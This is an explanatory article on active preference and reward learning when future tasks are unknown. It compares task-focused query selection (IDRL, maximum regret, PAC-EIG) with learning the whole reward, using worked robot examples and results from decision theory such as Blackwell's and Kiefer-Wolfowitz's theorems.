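# Eliciting preferences when the future decision problems are not yet known

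## What does it mean to elicit preferences before the decisions are known?

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that someone or something else can decide on their behalf. Economists represent the result as a utility function. In machine learning, the same object is called a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much the person wants them. Often the decision is already known when the questions begin, as when a doctor asks a patient about two available treatments. Elicitation is harder when the questions have to be asked before the decision is known.

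A delivery robot's owner has an hour today to answer its questions. Tomorrow the robot will go to a town that nobody has chosen yet. In some towns the short cuts run over grass, in others over gravel, and in others every street is paved. The robot can make only a limited number of queries (a query is one question, such as a request for a rating or a choice between two routes), and some of the answers will probably concern ground it never encounters.

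Software assistants face the same problem. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents that serve one user for months, booking a hotel now and a flight later. An agent that considers only the hotel booking will not ask which seat the user prefers on a plane. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such omissions hurt performance when the user is no longer available to answer. It gave 20 simulated users hidden standing rules, had eight language-model agents do everyday jobs while the users could answer questions, and then set tasks that depended on the rules after the users had left. Without special instructions, the agents got between 15.0 and 23.7 per cent of these later tasks right. When given the relevant rule, they got 82.5 to 96.7 per cent right. Telling the agents to ask one question per session helped little.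 Seven models complied, but at most about a tenth of each one's questions concerned a rule that mattered later. The exact figures will not last, because the users are simulated and the models date from the spring of 2026, but they suggest that the difficulty is knowing what to ask.

There are still ordinary reasons to ask early. The person may be out of reach later, as in that test, or answers may be easier or safer to collect in one setting than in another. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that learns from a person's judgements of simulated behaviour before it moves in the real world.

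### The order of events

Stripped down, the process has four steps.

1. The system chooses a query and puts it to the person.
2. The person answers, and the system updates its posterior, which is its set of probabilities over possible reward functions given the answers so far. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the budget of queries runs out.
3. The task arrives.
4. The system acts, using the reward it has learned.

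A task is a decision problem, consisting of an environment and any goal specific to it. The environment is the situation in which the system acts, especially its dynamics, meaning which actions lead to which states. For the delivery robot, this is a street map with its surfaces. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add together two rewards, one that belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks, and one that comes with the task and is known to the system. In their example of a self-driving car, the reward for completing a parallel park is easy to write down, but courtesy to other drivers is not, and a car without it may park neatly while blocking in the cars next to it. For the delivery robot, the task reward is for getting a particular parcel to a particular door, and the queries have to uncover the owner's lasting views on grass and gravel.

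The problem is hard because step 3 comes after step 2, so the robot learns about the town too late to change its questions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) includes an experiment with this order. A robot crosses a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It starts its questioning from one map (arid highlands) and then has to act on three others (crossroads pass, coastal village and forest desert).

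### Rewards, environments and policies

Most of this work assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a piece of behaviour, such as the length of a route or the distance it covers on grass. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight, so learning the reward means learning the weights.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the robot study, provides an example. In its user study, the intended weights for a delivery route were −1.0 for path length, −0.1 for distance on paving or concrete, −2.0 for distance on grass and −5.0 for distance on asphalt, all of which the researchers then scaled down by a common factor. Under the unscaled weights, a fully paved route 10 units long has a reward of −10 − 1 = −11. A route 6 units long, half paving and half grass, has a reward of −6 − 0.3 − 6 = −12.3, so the longer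 route ranks higher. Only the ratios between the weights affect this ranking, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the routes unchanged. The ratios give the rates of exchange between features of a route. With these weights, replacing one unit of grass with paving is worth about 1.7 units of extra paved road.

Unlike a reward function, a policy specifies which action to take in each state, such as turning left at the church and going straight on at the bridge. If the environment never changes, a system can ignore rewards and copy the policy of someone who already knows the way. Amin and colleagues note that in that case, after a single demonstration, the system can repeat what it saw and do as well as the person. But another town may have no church, or turning left at its church may lead into a canal. The copied policy then gives no action or the wrong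 one, and it contains no record of why turning left was right in the first town.

The reward does record why, because it scores length and terrain. Those exist in every town, so the robot can take the new map, score each available route and choose the best. This is the old argument for learning rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made it in 2000, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument more cautiously, saying that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward "can, in principle, transfer".

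The hedge is needed because three conditions must hold. The system needs a map of the new environment so that it can plan there. The features must mean the same thing there as before. Tung, Hayes and Roncone explicitly assume known features and a true reward that holds across environments, which leaves only the weights to learn. Finally, the answers must have determined the part of the reward that the new task uses. They may not have, because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. For example, a robot that has only seen its owner choose among paved streets has learned nothing about how its owner values grass.

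### What an answer reveals

People's answers are noisy. In the usual model of a choice between two options, known as Boltzmann rationality, the person is more likely to pick the better option when the difference in reward is larger. If option A's reward exceeds option B's by d, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is 50 per cent at d = 0, 73 per cent at d = 1 and about 95 per cent at d = 3. Here the overall size of the weights does matter, because larger weights make the person's choices more consistent. For the two routes above, with the weights before scaling, d is 1.3 and the owner picks the paved route 79 per cent of the time. Doubling all the weights raises this to 93 per cent.

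Bayes' rule then gives the posterior by reweighting each candidate reward in proportion to how well it predicted the answer. Suppose the robot considers just two possibilities, equally likely at first. Either the owner dislikes grass (weight −2.0) or treats it like paving (weight −0.1). In the second case the short route scores −6.6, and the owner would choose the long one only about 1 per cent of the time. If the owner chooses the long paved route, the probability that the owner dislikes grass rises from 50 to 98 per cent. If the owner chooses the grass, that probability falls only to 18 per cent, because an owner who dislikes grass would still choose it about one time in five.

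Information gain measures how useful a query is before anyone answers it, as the expected reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about a stated quantity. In the two-candidate case, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the query about the two routes removes 0.55 bits on average. A query about two identical routes would remove none. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that the measure also favours questions that people can answer with confidence. They note that finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so in practice systems pick the most informative next query, update, and repeat. CRED still selects its queries by this criterion.

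The stated quantity determines which questions the robot asks. A robot can aim to reduce its uncertainty about all the weights, about which of two routes is better, or about the choices it expects to face in a certain kind of town. Most of the disagreement over how to elicit preferences early is about which quantity to choose.

Regret is the value lost, measured by the person's true reward, when the system acts on the reward it has learned. If the owner dislikes grass and the robot has learned otherwise, it takes the short route and the regret is 12.3 − 11 = 1.3. In a town without grass, the same error causes no regret. The regret from an error therefore depends on the task, which is still unknown when the robot asks its questions, so an overall score has to combine the regrets from different towns in some way. One way is to average the regret over the task distribution, the probabilities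 with which the possible tasks will occur. Villin and colleagues instead take the worst case over a given set of environments.

### The grass-and-gravel example

Realistic cases soon require a computer, so this example is small enough to compare strategies by hand. The robot needs two numbers from its owner: how many minutes of detour the owner would accept to avoid grass, and how many to avoid gravel. Before any query, its belief about each number is a bell curve with variance 1, so its best guess is typically off by about a minute. The two numbers are independent, so the robot learns nothing about gravel from an answer about grass.

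Each query measures one of the numbers. The robot asks how long a detour is worth taking to keep off the grass, and the owner's reply is the true figure plus an error that also has variance 1. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) covers a general class of such queries, in which the answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus bell-curve noise. The paper includes a proof that a belief that starts as a bell curve (strictly, a Gaussian process) keeps that form after every answer, which makes the arithmetic easy. The robot's precision about a number, which is one divided by the variance, starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each answer about that number, so after n answers the remaining variance is 1/(1 + n).

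The first query about grass therefore halves the variance, from 1 to 1/2. The second reduces it to 1/3 and the third to 1/4. The first query provides half a bit of information and the second 0.29 bits. Each further query provides less, but always more than zero. The variance depends only on the number of queries, not on the owner's answers, so the robot can plan all its queries in advance. It cannot do this with comparisons between routes, because the best next question then depends on the answers so far.

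The robot has ten queries. When it reaches its town, the task turns out to use only one of the two numbers. The loss is the squared error of the robot's estimate of that number, so if the robot estimates it with its average belief, the expected loss equals the remaining variance.

Squared error agrees with regret in a simple case. Suppose the owner would accept a detour of up to 5 minutes to avoid grass, but the robot believes the limit is 6. The robot chooses wrongly only when the detour takes between 5 and 6 minutes, where it walks round but should cut across. A larger error widens this range and raises the average time wasted on each detour within it. If detours of all lengths in the range are equally common, the two effects multiply, and expected regret grows with the square of the error.

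The example is simplified. The only limit on queries is that there are ten of them, the owner never changes their mind, and tastes for different terrains are treated as independent, though real ones are surely correlated. These simplifications leave only the choice of how to divide the ten queries between grass and gravel, and whether to ask them now.

### Four ways to spend the questions

The robot can choose its queries for the one task it is expected to face. If the owner is fairly sure that the robot will go to a town full of lawns, all ten queries concern grass. Lindner and colleagues' method similarly starts from a given environment, looks for the policies that might still be best there, and asks only queries that help tell them apart. Decision theorists had already developed the underlying idea separately. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*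 (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) uses the problem at hand to guide which utilities to elicit, and *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) observes that good or even optimal decisions do not require complete utility information.

It can ask about everything, which here means five queries on each number. In that case, it chooses questions by their information gain about the full set of weights, as in the method of Bıyık and colleagues, without considering any particular task.

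The system can weight its queries by an assumed task distribution, which is the designer's guess at how likely each future task is. A robot that will probably, but not certainly, meet grass would ask mostly about grass and keep a few queries for gravel. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives a general form of this method, in which the designer specifies a distribution over the cases that will need predictions and the system picks the query that most reduces its expected uncertainty about them. Ellis and colleagues likewise judge a query by how well the resulting reward would agree with the true one on behaviour typical of where the system will be used. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' web agent estimates how many tasks of each kind lie ahead, such as flight bookings or restaurant reservations, and multiplies each count by how much an answer would help with one such task.

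Alternatively, the robot can save its ten queries until it reaches the town and sees what the ground is like. Amin and colleagues study a version in which the system proposes a policy for each task as it comes, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal would lose more than a set amount. Waiting puts step 3 before step 1, so the robot doesn't have to guess about the future, provided that the owner can still answer when it arrives.

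## How many questions are saved by asking only about one expected decision?

The narrowest of the four ways to use the robot's ten queries is to ask them all about the task the owner expects, here grass. If the grass task comes, the expected loss is 1/(1 + 10), or 0.091. If the gravel task comes instead, the answers don't help, and the loss is still 1, as it was before the first question.

A robot that divided its questions evenly between the two kinds of ground would need twenty to learn as much about grass, so asking only about grass saves half the questions. With ten kinds of ground, it would save nine in ten. The saving depends on how much of the reward the expected task does not use.

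In this example, it is obvious which queries belong to which task. Usually the system has to work this out, because the relevant rewards depend on where it can go and what it can do there.

### Finding the questions that separate the best policies

Lindner and colleagues' method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), needs a model of the environment, a posterior over reward functions and a list of possible queries.

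1. Draw a handful of plausible reward functions from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for each of them in the given environment. These are the candidate policies.
3. Take the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain. (A policy's return, G, is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less.)
4. Ask the query whose answer is expected to tell most about that difference, and update the posterior.

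When the queries run out, the system averages over the posterior and computes the best policy for the average reward. Steps 3 and 4 are the heart of the method, and each has a formula:

(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ of H( G(π) − G(π′) | D )

q* = argmax over q of I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; y | D )

Here π and π′ range over the candidate policies, H is entropy, I is information gain, D is the answers so far, and y is the answer to query q. "Argmax" means the choice that maximizes the expression.

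Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to seek information about which policy is best. The system would have to track probabilities over all possible policies, which is rarely feasible, and it would use queries to distinguish policies that are almost equally good. The difference in return between two policies is a single number, and the system can stop asking about it once it is certain that the difference is small.

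If the beliefs are bell curves, as in the grass-and-gravel example, both formulas reduce to variances. Step 3 chooses the pair of policies whose difference in value has the largest variance, and step 4 chooses the query that would leave that variance smallest. The difference is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times how much more often one policy visits it than the other. A state that both policies visit equally often adds nothing to the difference, however uncertain its reward is.

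### Four foods and a wall

In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person in a small walled grid. It can make four moves, and more food is always better. It may ask the person to rate any of four items: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both take the cherry and neither takes the pear, so the robot only has to compare the apple with the corn. IDRL needs two ratings to do this, while a system designed to learn the whole reward would ask for all four.

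Suppose that the robot's belief about each food has variance 1, that the beliefs are independent and that ratings are exact. The difference in value between the two routes is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. A rating of the cherry or the pear leaves this variance at 2. A rating of the apple lowers it to 1, and a rating of the corn then lowers it to 0. The robot can therefore choose the better route after two ratings, without learning whether the person likes cherries or pears.

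If a wall is then moved so that the robot can reach the pear but not the corn, the two best routes become cherry and apple, or cherry and pear. The robot's old answers cover the apple but not the pear, and the rating of the corn is no longer useful. The difference in value between the two routes now has a variance of 1, all of it from the pear. If the apple was rated half a unit above the robot's average guess for a food, the robot will take the apple, and there is a 31 per cent chance that the pear was the better choice. If the person is still available, one more question will show which is better, and the total of three questions is still less than four. Otherwise, the robot has to choose without knowing the pear's value.

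If the choice for another wall were between the cherry and the pear, neither of the two answers would help, and the variance would be back at 2.

The example assumes that preferences are independent, which makes the result look slightly worse than it would be in reality. People who like apples may tend to like pears, and a robot that knew this could use one preference to learn something about the other. But the robot did not choose its questions for that purpose, so any such help would be luck.

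### How large was the saving in experiments?

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated people whose answers came from a reward function hidden from the system. The main comparison was with choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward. Other methods compared included random choice and expected improvement, a rule for finding the highest-scoring items.

One of the small test environments shows why looking for high scores is not enough. A road forks, and on either branch the robot drifts back and forth at random, whatever it does. Every state on the first branch is worth 0.8. The best state on the second is worth 0.91, but the average there is only about 0.62. A system that looks for the best single state will favor the second branch, even though the robot would do better on average on the first.

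In a driving simulator, where a car shares a three-lane road with another car, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries than the other methods, but its lead over choosing queries for information gain about the whole reward was small. Only four features of the reward vary in this simulator (lane position, speed, heading and distance to the other car). Almost any manoeuvre probably involves all four, so there are few irrelevant questions to skip.

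The lead was much larger in a MuJoCo physics simulation where a robot had to move forward along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The simulated person rated short clips of movement. The reward had separate weights for each cell, 39 in all, and each method could make only 20 queries, too few for any method to determine them all. The table gives the regret of the final policy for two robot bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

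| How the system chose its 20 queries | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies every round | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved farther along as the policy learned to walk or swim. With this approach, each run took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the other methods. Computing the candidates only once cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but removed much of IDRL's advantage.

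The largest test used eight standard MuJoCo tasks, a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 comparisons of clips. On average, IDRL reached good policies sooner, but results varied considerably between tasks. It clearly outperformed the alternatives on Hopper, matched them on Walker2d and did worse than random choice on HalfCheetah, with only five runs per task. The narrow method can evidently do worse than alternatives when the reward model is a rough approximation and the list of possible queries is poor.

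A related method was published a year earlier in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020). A robot shows a person two paths, each the best under some plausible set of weights, chosen so that mistaking one set of weights for the other would do the most harm. The regret of a path under weights w is its cost divided by the cost of the best path, both measured by w. To score a pair, the robot adds the regret of each path under the other's weights and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two sets of weights. It picks the pair with the highest score.

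On the four-feature driving task, maximum-regret querying and a rival method that sought information about the weights did equally well after ten queries to simulated users. Maximum-regret querying did better on a task where more of the weights could be ignored. In that test, a mobile robot could cross or avoid 18 marked areas, which gave 19 weights including the one for travel time. Maximum-regret querying found the right path in nearly every trial after five questions, while the rival's average path after eight questions was still about 15 per cent worse than the best one. Lindner and colleagues had less success with the method when they rebuilt it for their own driving test, but they had no access to the original code and had to change the regret formula to allow for negative rewards.

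### Asking where the current policy might be wrong

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) target their questions at the regret of the policy that the system would use now. For each query, the system picks a starting state and an expert demonstrates what to do from there. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected return is within ε of the best possible.

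Information gain about the policy's total regret is a seemingly obvious measure that can assign zero value to a useful query. The paper illustrates this with a choice of three actions. The current policy takes a safe action worth 0. One of the other two is worth 50 and the other −100, but the system is uncertain which is which. The policy's regret is therefore certain to be 50, so a query would have zero information gain, although a single demonstration would probably show the system how to gain 50.

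PAC-EIG (the second half stands for expected information gain) avoids this by comparing the policy's action with each alternative separately. For every state and every alternative action, it asks how much better the alternative would be, and sorts the result into three classes: no better, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, says how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. If E is the full set of these classes, r is the whole reward function and τ is the demonstration that the expert would give from state s, the two rules in the paper are:

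PAC-EIG(s) = I( τ ; E | s, D )

Reward-EIG(s) = I( τ ; r | s, D )

Reward-EIG is the broad counterpart to PAC-EIG. In a grid that contains mud, water and lava, each with an unknown penalty, PAC-EIG assigns no value to further questions about lava once the system is sure that its policy should avoid it. Reward-EIG may still favor questions that measure exactly how bad lava is. The extra knowledge doesn't improve the policy in that grid, but it would be useful on a map where every route crosses either lava or water.

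The experiments ran both rules on 16 random instances of each test environment. In a 10-by-10 grid where every state had its own random reward and the robot could start from only two places, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the current policy would visit it performed best. It reached zero regret by the 50th query, where each query asked for the expert's action in one state. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, an older rule that queries the states where the policy's loss could plausibly be largest, still had higher regret at that point. PAC-EIG without the weighting did only about as well as those two. The saving in this grid therefore came from giving little or no weight to states the robot would seldom or never enter, rather than from targeting regret alone.

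Results on an 8-by-8 grid support this reading. The robot could start anywhere, so the whole grid mattered, and the regret-seeking and reward-seeking rules had similar regret and learned similar amounts about the reward.

PAC-EIG also has a theorem that gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy meets the PAC standard. With the settings of the 10-by-10 test (ε and δ both 0.1), the limit is about nine trillion, which is useless as a forecast, and the paper does not claim that it is tight. But the theorem guarantees that the questioning will not stall for ever. An earlier rule, which picks the states where the expert's action is hardest to predict, stalled by repeatedly querying a jail cell in which all actions have the same effect.

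These results come from small grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) later tested Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where both did much better than random querying. The paper did not test PAC-EIG there.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical decision that is known in advance, the choice between levodopa and dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease. The drugs affect 13 outcomes, from tremor to hallucinations, and clinicians are asked which of two outcome profiles they would prefer. Given how each drug tends to change the outcomes, the method picks the comparisons that are most informative about which drug would be better for the patients concerned. On partly simulated data from a real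 group of patients, it led to better treatment choices than existing selection rules did with the same number of comparisons. Asking only about this decision suits the problem because clinicians have little time and the two drugs are unlikely to change soon. If a third drug with other side effects became an option, the answers already collected might not be enough to choose well.

### Did anyone move the wall?

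Lindner and colleagues evaluated each policy only in the environment for which the system had chosen its questions, so they did not test their learned rewards in a changed environment. They warn that IDRL "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well", and their measurements support this. In the small environments, IDRL usually had a larger error over the whole reward than the other methods, even though its policies were better. Bajgar and colleagues' grid tests also used each learned reward only in the grid where it was learned.

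Wilde and colleagues came closer by checking whether estimates of a user's weights that produced a good path in one scene also produced good paths in others. They simulated 40 users and generated 200 estimates for each. This tests the estimates, but not the questions a robot would ask to obtain them. In the driving task, where the new scenes differed in the starting state of the other car, good estimates mostly stayed good, with a correlation of 0.92 between the errors in the old and new scenes. With more features, the correlation fell to 0.80. The closeness of the estimated weights to the true ones predicted performance in the new scenes much less well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27.

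For the mobile robot with 18 marked areas, there was no correlation. Speed and lane position matter on every stretch of road, so getting them right in one scene teaches a driver something about the next. Each marked area, however, has its own weight, so a robot may find the best path between one pair of points without asking about the areas between another pair. This was also the test in which maximum-regret querying saved the most questions. After ten queries, the robot nearly always had the right path, but its estimate of the weights was as poor as under the competing method.

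## Does learning the whole reward function keep every option open?

When future tasks are unknown, it seems safest to choose each query for its information gain about the whole reward function. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed information gain as a measure of what an experiment provides, and applied it where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

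With only ten queries, though, the system must still choose which questions to ask. Its choice would keep every option open if the query with the highest information gain were also at least as good as the alternatives for every task that might follow. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of answers is at least as good as another for every task, and they are rarely met.

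### When is one question better for every task?

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of answers more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. For example, a source is more informative than a degraded copy of it. Suppose the robot's owner answers a question about grass with an error of variance 1, and a neighbour passes the answer on with some further error. The robot never needs the neighbour if it can hear the owner, because it could reproduce the neighbour's version by adding random noise to the owner's.

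Blackwell's theorem is that there are no other cases. One source is better for every decision problem only if someone who has its answers could produce the other's by adding randomness. The 1951 paper proves this for two possible truths, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removes an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a third equivalent condition, which Morris DeGroot published in 1962: the better source lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. (A measure is concave if, on average, an answer can't increase it. Entropy and variance both qualify.)

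Most pairs of queries fail this test. For example, given an answer about grass and an answer about gravel, neither is a noisy version of the other. Ten queries can be divided between grass and gravel in eleven ways, and no division is at least as good as another for both tasks, because each extra query about one means one fewer about the other. In this example, the theorem rules out only plans that leave queries unused.

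Even between two questions about the same preference, which one is better can depend on the decision the robot later faces. In the earlier case with two candidate rewards, the owner's choice between a partly grassy route and a paved one 10 units long moves the probability that the owner dislikes grass from 50 per cent to either 98 or 18. If the paved route is only 7 units long, the probability moves to either 80 or 1 per cent. With two candidates and two possible answers, Blackwell's condition requires the better question to move the probability at least as far in both directions, and neither of these does. Only the 7-unit question can help a robot that must be 95 per cent sure that the owner doesn't mind before it crosses a lawn. If the robot must instead be 95 per cent sure that the owner does mind before it makes a long detour, it can benefit only from the 10-unit question.

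With three candidate rewards, a tiny change in how often the owner answers yes can undo the ranking of two questions. This example is adapted from Blackwell, with slightly different numbers. The owner says yes to question A 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the time under the first, second and third candidates, and to question B 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the time. Question A is then at least as useful as B for every task. If the 60 becomes 61, this is no longer true. Suppose a task depends only on whether the second candidate is the true one, and the other two are equally likely. Question A is useless for this task, because the owner says yes half the time either way. Question B now reveals a little, because its yes rates under the other two candidates average 50.5 per cent, compared with 50 under the second.

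### Which task does entropy stand for?

Information gain nevertheless ranks every pair of queries. The 10-unit question provides 0.55 bits and the 7-unit question 0.51, so a robot that maximizes information gain will ask the 10-unit question. Neither question is better for every task, so this ranking must give some tasks more weight than others.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as how much higher someone's expected payoff would be if they learned the truth before acting. They show that any measure of uncertainty that is concave and falls to zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. If the problem is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, as in the grass-and-gravel example, the cost is the variance.

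Entropy is the expected loss from not knowing the truth when the problem is to announce a probability for each possible truth and receive the logarithm of the probability given to the one that turns out to be right. Frankel and Kamenica credit this result to John Kelly in 1956. Someone who gave the truth a probability of zero would lose an infinite amount, and no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its expected loss. A delivery robot's mistakes lose it a finite number of minutes, so it doesn't face this problem.

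When there are only two candidates, each yes-or-no decision has a cut-off r, the probability at which it becomes right to switch from one action to the other. In this case, entropy also equals the total loss from uncertainty over decisions with every possible cut-off, each weighted by 1/(r(1 − r)). A cut-off of 50 per cent has a weight of 4, while one of 1 or 99 per cent has a weight of about 101. The weights add up to infinity, so no task distribution can have this shape. Weighting all cut-offs equally gives a measure proportional to the variance.

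The weighting can change which question is better. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be right. One question has a 32 per cent chance of settling which is right, and otherwise reveals nothing. A second question always gets an answer, which is correct 80 per cent of the time. The first has the higher information gain, 0.32 bits against 0.28, but the second removes more of the variance, 36 per cent against 32. A robot that acts on whichever candidate looks more likely would be right 80 per cent of the time after the second question and 66 per cent after the first. However, if the robot should change course only when it is 90 per cent sure, the second question is worthless, because its answer can make the robot only 80 per cent sure.

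Entropy still isn't an arbitrary choice. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) consider investors who fear ruin and can buy information before they invest. They rank sources of information by the prices at which such investors would refuse them. For a given prior, the expected fall in entropy reproduces this ranking, whatever the investors' wealth, their other preferences or the investments on offer. This covers a wide class of decisions, and a designer whose tasks resemble these has a good reason to use entropy. But the designer would then be making an assumption about the tasks, which broad learning was supposed to avoid.

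### The best case for learning everything

The case for learning the whole reward function is much stronger when the reward is linear in known features and each answer is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. In *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960), Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that two aims that seem different then lead to the same plan. One is to learn all the weights together as precisely as possible, which gives a D-optimal plan, named after the determinant it maximizes. The other is to make the least certain prediction as certain as possible, which gives a G-optimal plan.

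Let f(x) be the list of features that query x measures, and p(x) the share of the budget spent on x. The information that the plan collects and the relative variance of its prediction at x are

M = Σ p(x) f(x) f(x)ᵀ

d(x) = f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

The theorem is that a plan maximizes the determinant of M exactly when it minimizes the largest value of d(x). For such a plan, the largest d(x) equals k, the number of weights. With n queries and noise of variance σ², the least certain prediction therefore has variance σ²k/n. So a system that chooses its queries to learn all the weights in this sense also makes its worst-case prediction variance as small as possible.

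The grass-and-gravel example meets the conditions. If the robot asks n queries about grass and 10 − n about gravel, the remaining variances are 1/(1 + n) and 1/(11 − n), and the total information gain is ½ log₂[(1 + n)(11 − n)] bits, which is largest when n is 5. A robot that picks the most informative query each time reaches this even split by alternating between the two.

| Queries (grass, gravel) | Information gain, bits | Loss if grass comes | Loss if gravel comes |
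|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 1.73 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 8, 2 | 2.38 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 7, 3 | 2.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 5, 5 | 2.58 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The even split leaves a loss of 1/6 in either task, which is the lowest possible worst case. Compared with asking all ten queries about grass, it nearly doubles the loss if the task involves grass, but cuts the loss to a sixth if it involves gravel. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem doesn't use a prior. Without a prior, the even split would leave a variance of 1/5 for each weight, which equals the theorem's k/n for k = 2 weights and n = 10 queries. The prior lowers both variances slightly, and the even split is still the best plan.

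The guarantee assumes that the features are linearly independent, the set of possible feature lists is closed and bounded, the noise is equally large for every query, and the predictions that matter lie in the same region as the queries. The plan may assign fractions of a query, so with a small budget the best plan that uses whole queries may only come close to the guarantee.

The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the robot can ask only about detours round a single stretch of gravel, but every trip in the gravel town has two such stretches. An error in the gravel number then counts double, so the squared error counts four times. The even split leaves a loss of 4/6, or 0.67, in that town. Two queries about grass and eight about gravel would reduce the worst-case loss to 0.44. Information gain would still be highest for the even split, because the queries and the prior are the same as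 before.

People's choices between routes don't satisfy the noise condition either. Under the Boltzmann model, the information from a choice about the difference in reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first route. A choice between equally good routes therefore provides more than five times as much information about the difference as one that the owner makes the same way 95 per cent of the time. Which choices are nearly even depends on the weights, which the robot is trying to learn. Villin and colleagues note that their rule for choosing environments, which targets the worst case, is related to G-optimal design. The rule would reduce to greedy D-optimal design if each environment provided information about one fixed combination of weights, whatever the weights were. Demonstrations depend on the weights, so Villin and colleagues need an initial phase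 of questioning to find out roughly where the weights lie.

Even where the theorem applies, the best worst case may be poor, because σ²k/n grows with the number of weights. If there were ten kinds of ground instead of two, the robot could ask one question about each, which would reduce every variance only from 1 to 1/2. With twenty kinds, it could not ask about ten of them.

### Infinite information and no use for it

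In a linear model, learning the weights is nearly the same task as predicting rewards, because one weight for grass applies to all grass. A more flexible model can learn about its weights without predicting any better, as an example in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* shows.

Suppose the robot's reward for crossing a piece of ground depends on the ground's wetness, x, and the robot knows only that the dependence is smooth. Its belief is a Gaussian process, which means a bell curve for the reward at every level of wetness, with correlations between nearby levels. Each bell curve has variance 1, as does the noise in the owner's answers. The correlation between the rewards at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²), which is 0.37 for levels one unit apart and about 0.0001 for levels three units apart. In the town where the robot will work, wetness always lies between 0 and 1.

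Now let the robot ask M questions, at the levels M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the levels are 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They are so far apart that the answers are practically independent, and each provides half a bit, just as the first query about grass did. The total is 5 bits, almost twice what the best plan provides in the grass-and-gravel example. But the correlation between any of these answers and any reward the robot will need is at most e⁻⁸¹, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁶. As M increases, the information about the reward function grows without limit, while the information about the rewards the robot needs goes to zero.

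A rule that maximizes information about the whole function may choose those questions, though no person would. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) point out in *Test Distribution–Aware Active Learning* that in a similar one-dimensional example, the score rises with distance from the existing data and reaches its maximum at plus or minus infinity. In practice, only the list of available queries limits how extreme the rule's choices can be. A longer list usually contains more extreme queries, so adding queries can make the rule's choices worse.

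*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* includes a test of this prediction. A Gaussian-process model learned to sort points on a plane into two classes, starting with four labelled points and adding more until it had 50. The added points were chosen for how much information their labels would give about the model, from pools of 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points. Each increase in pool size made the final classifier less accurate. With the largest pool, over 100 runs, it did much worse than a model whose labelled points were picked at random.

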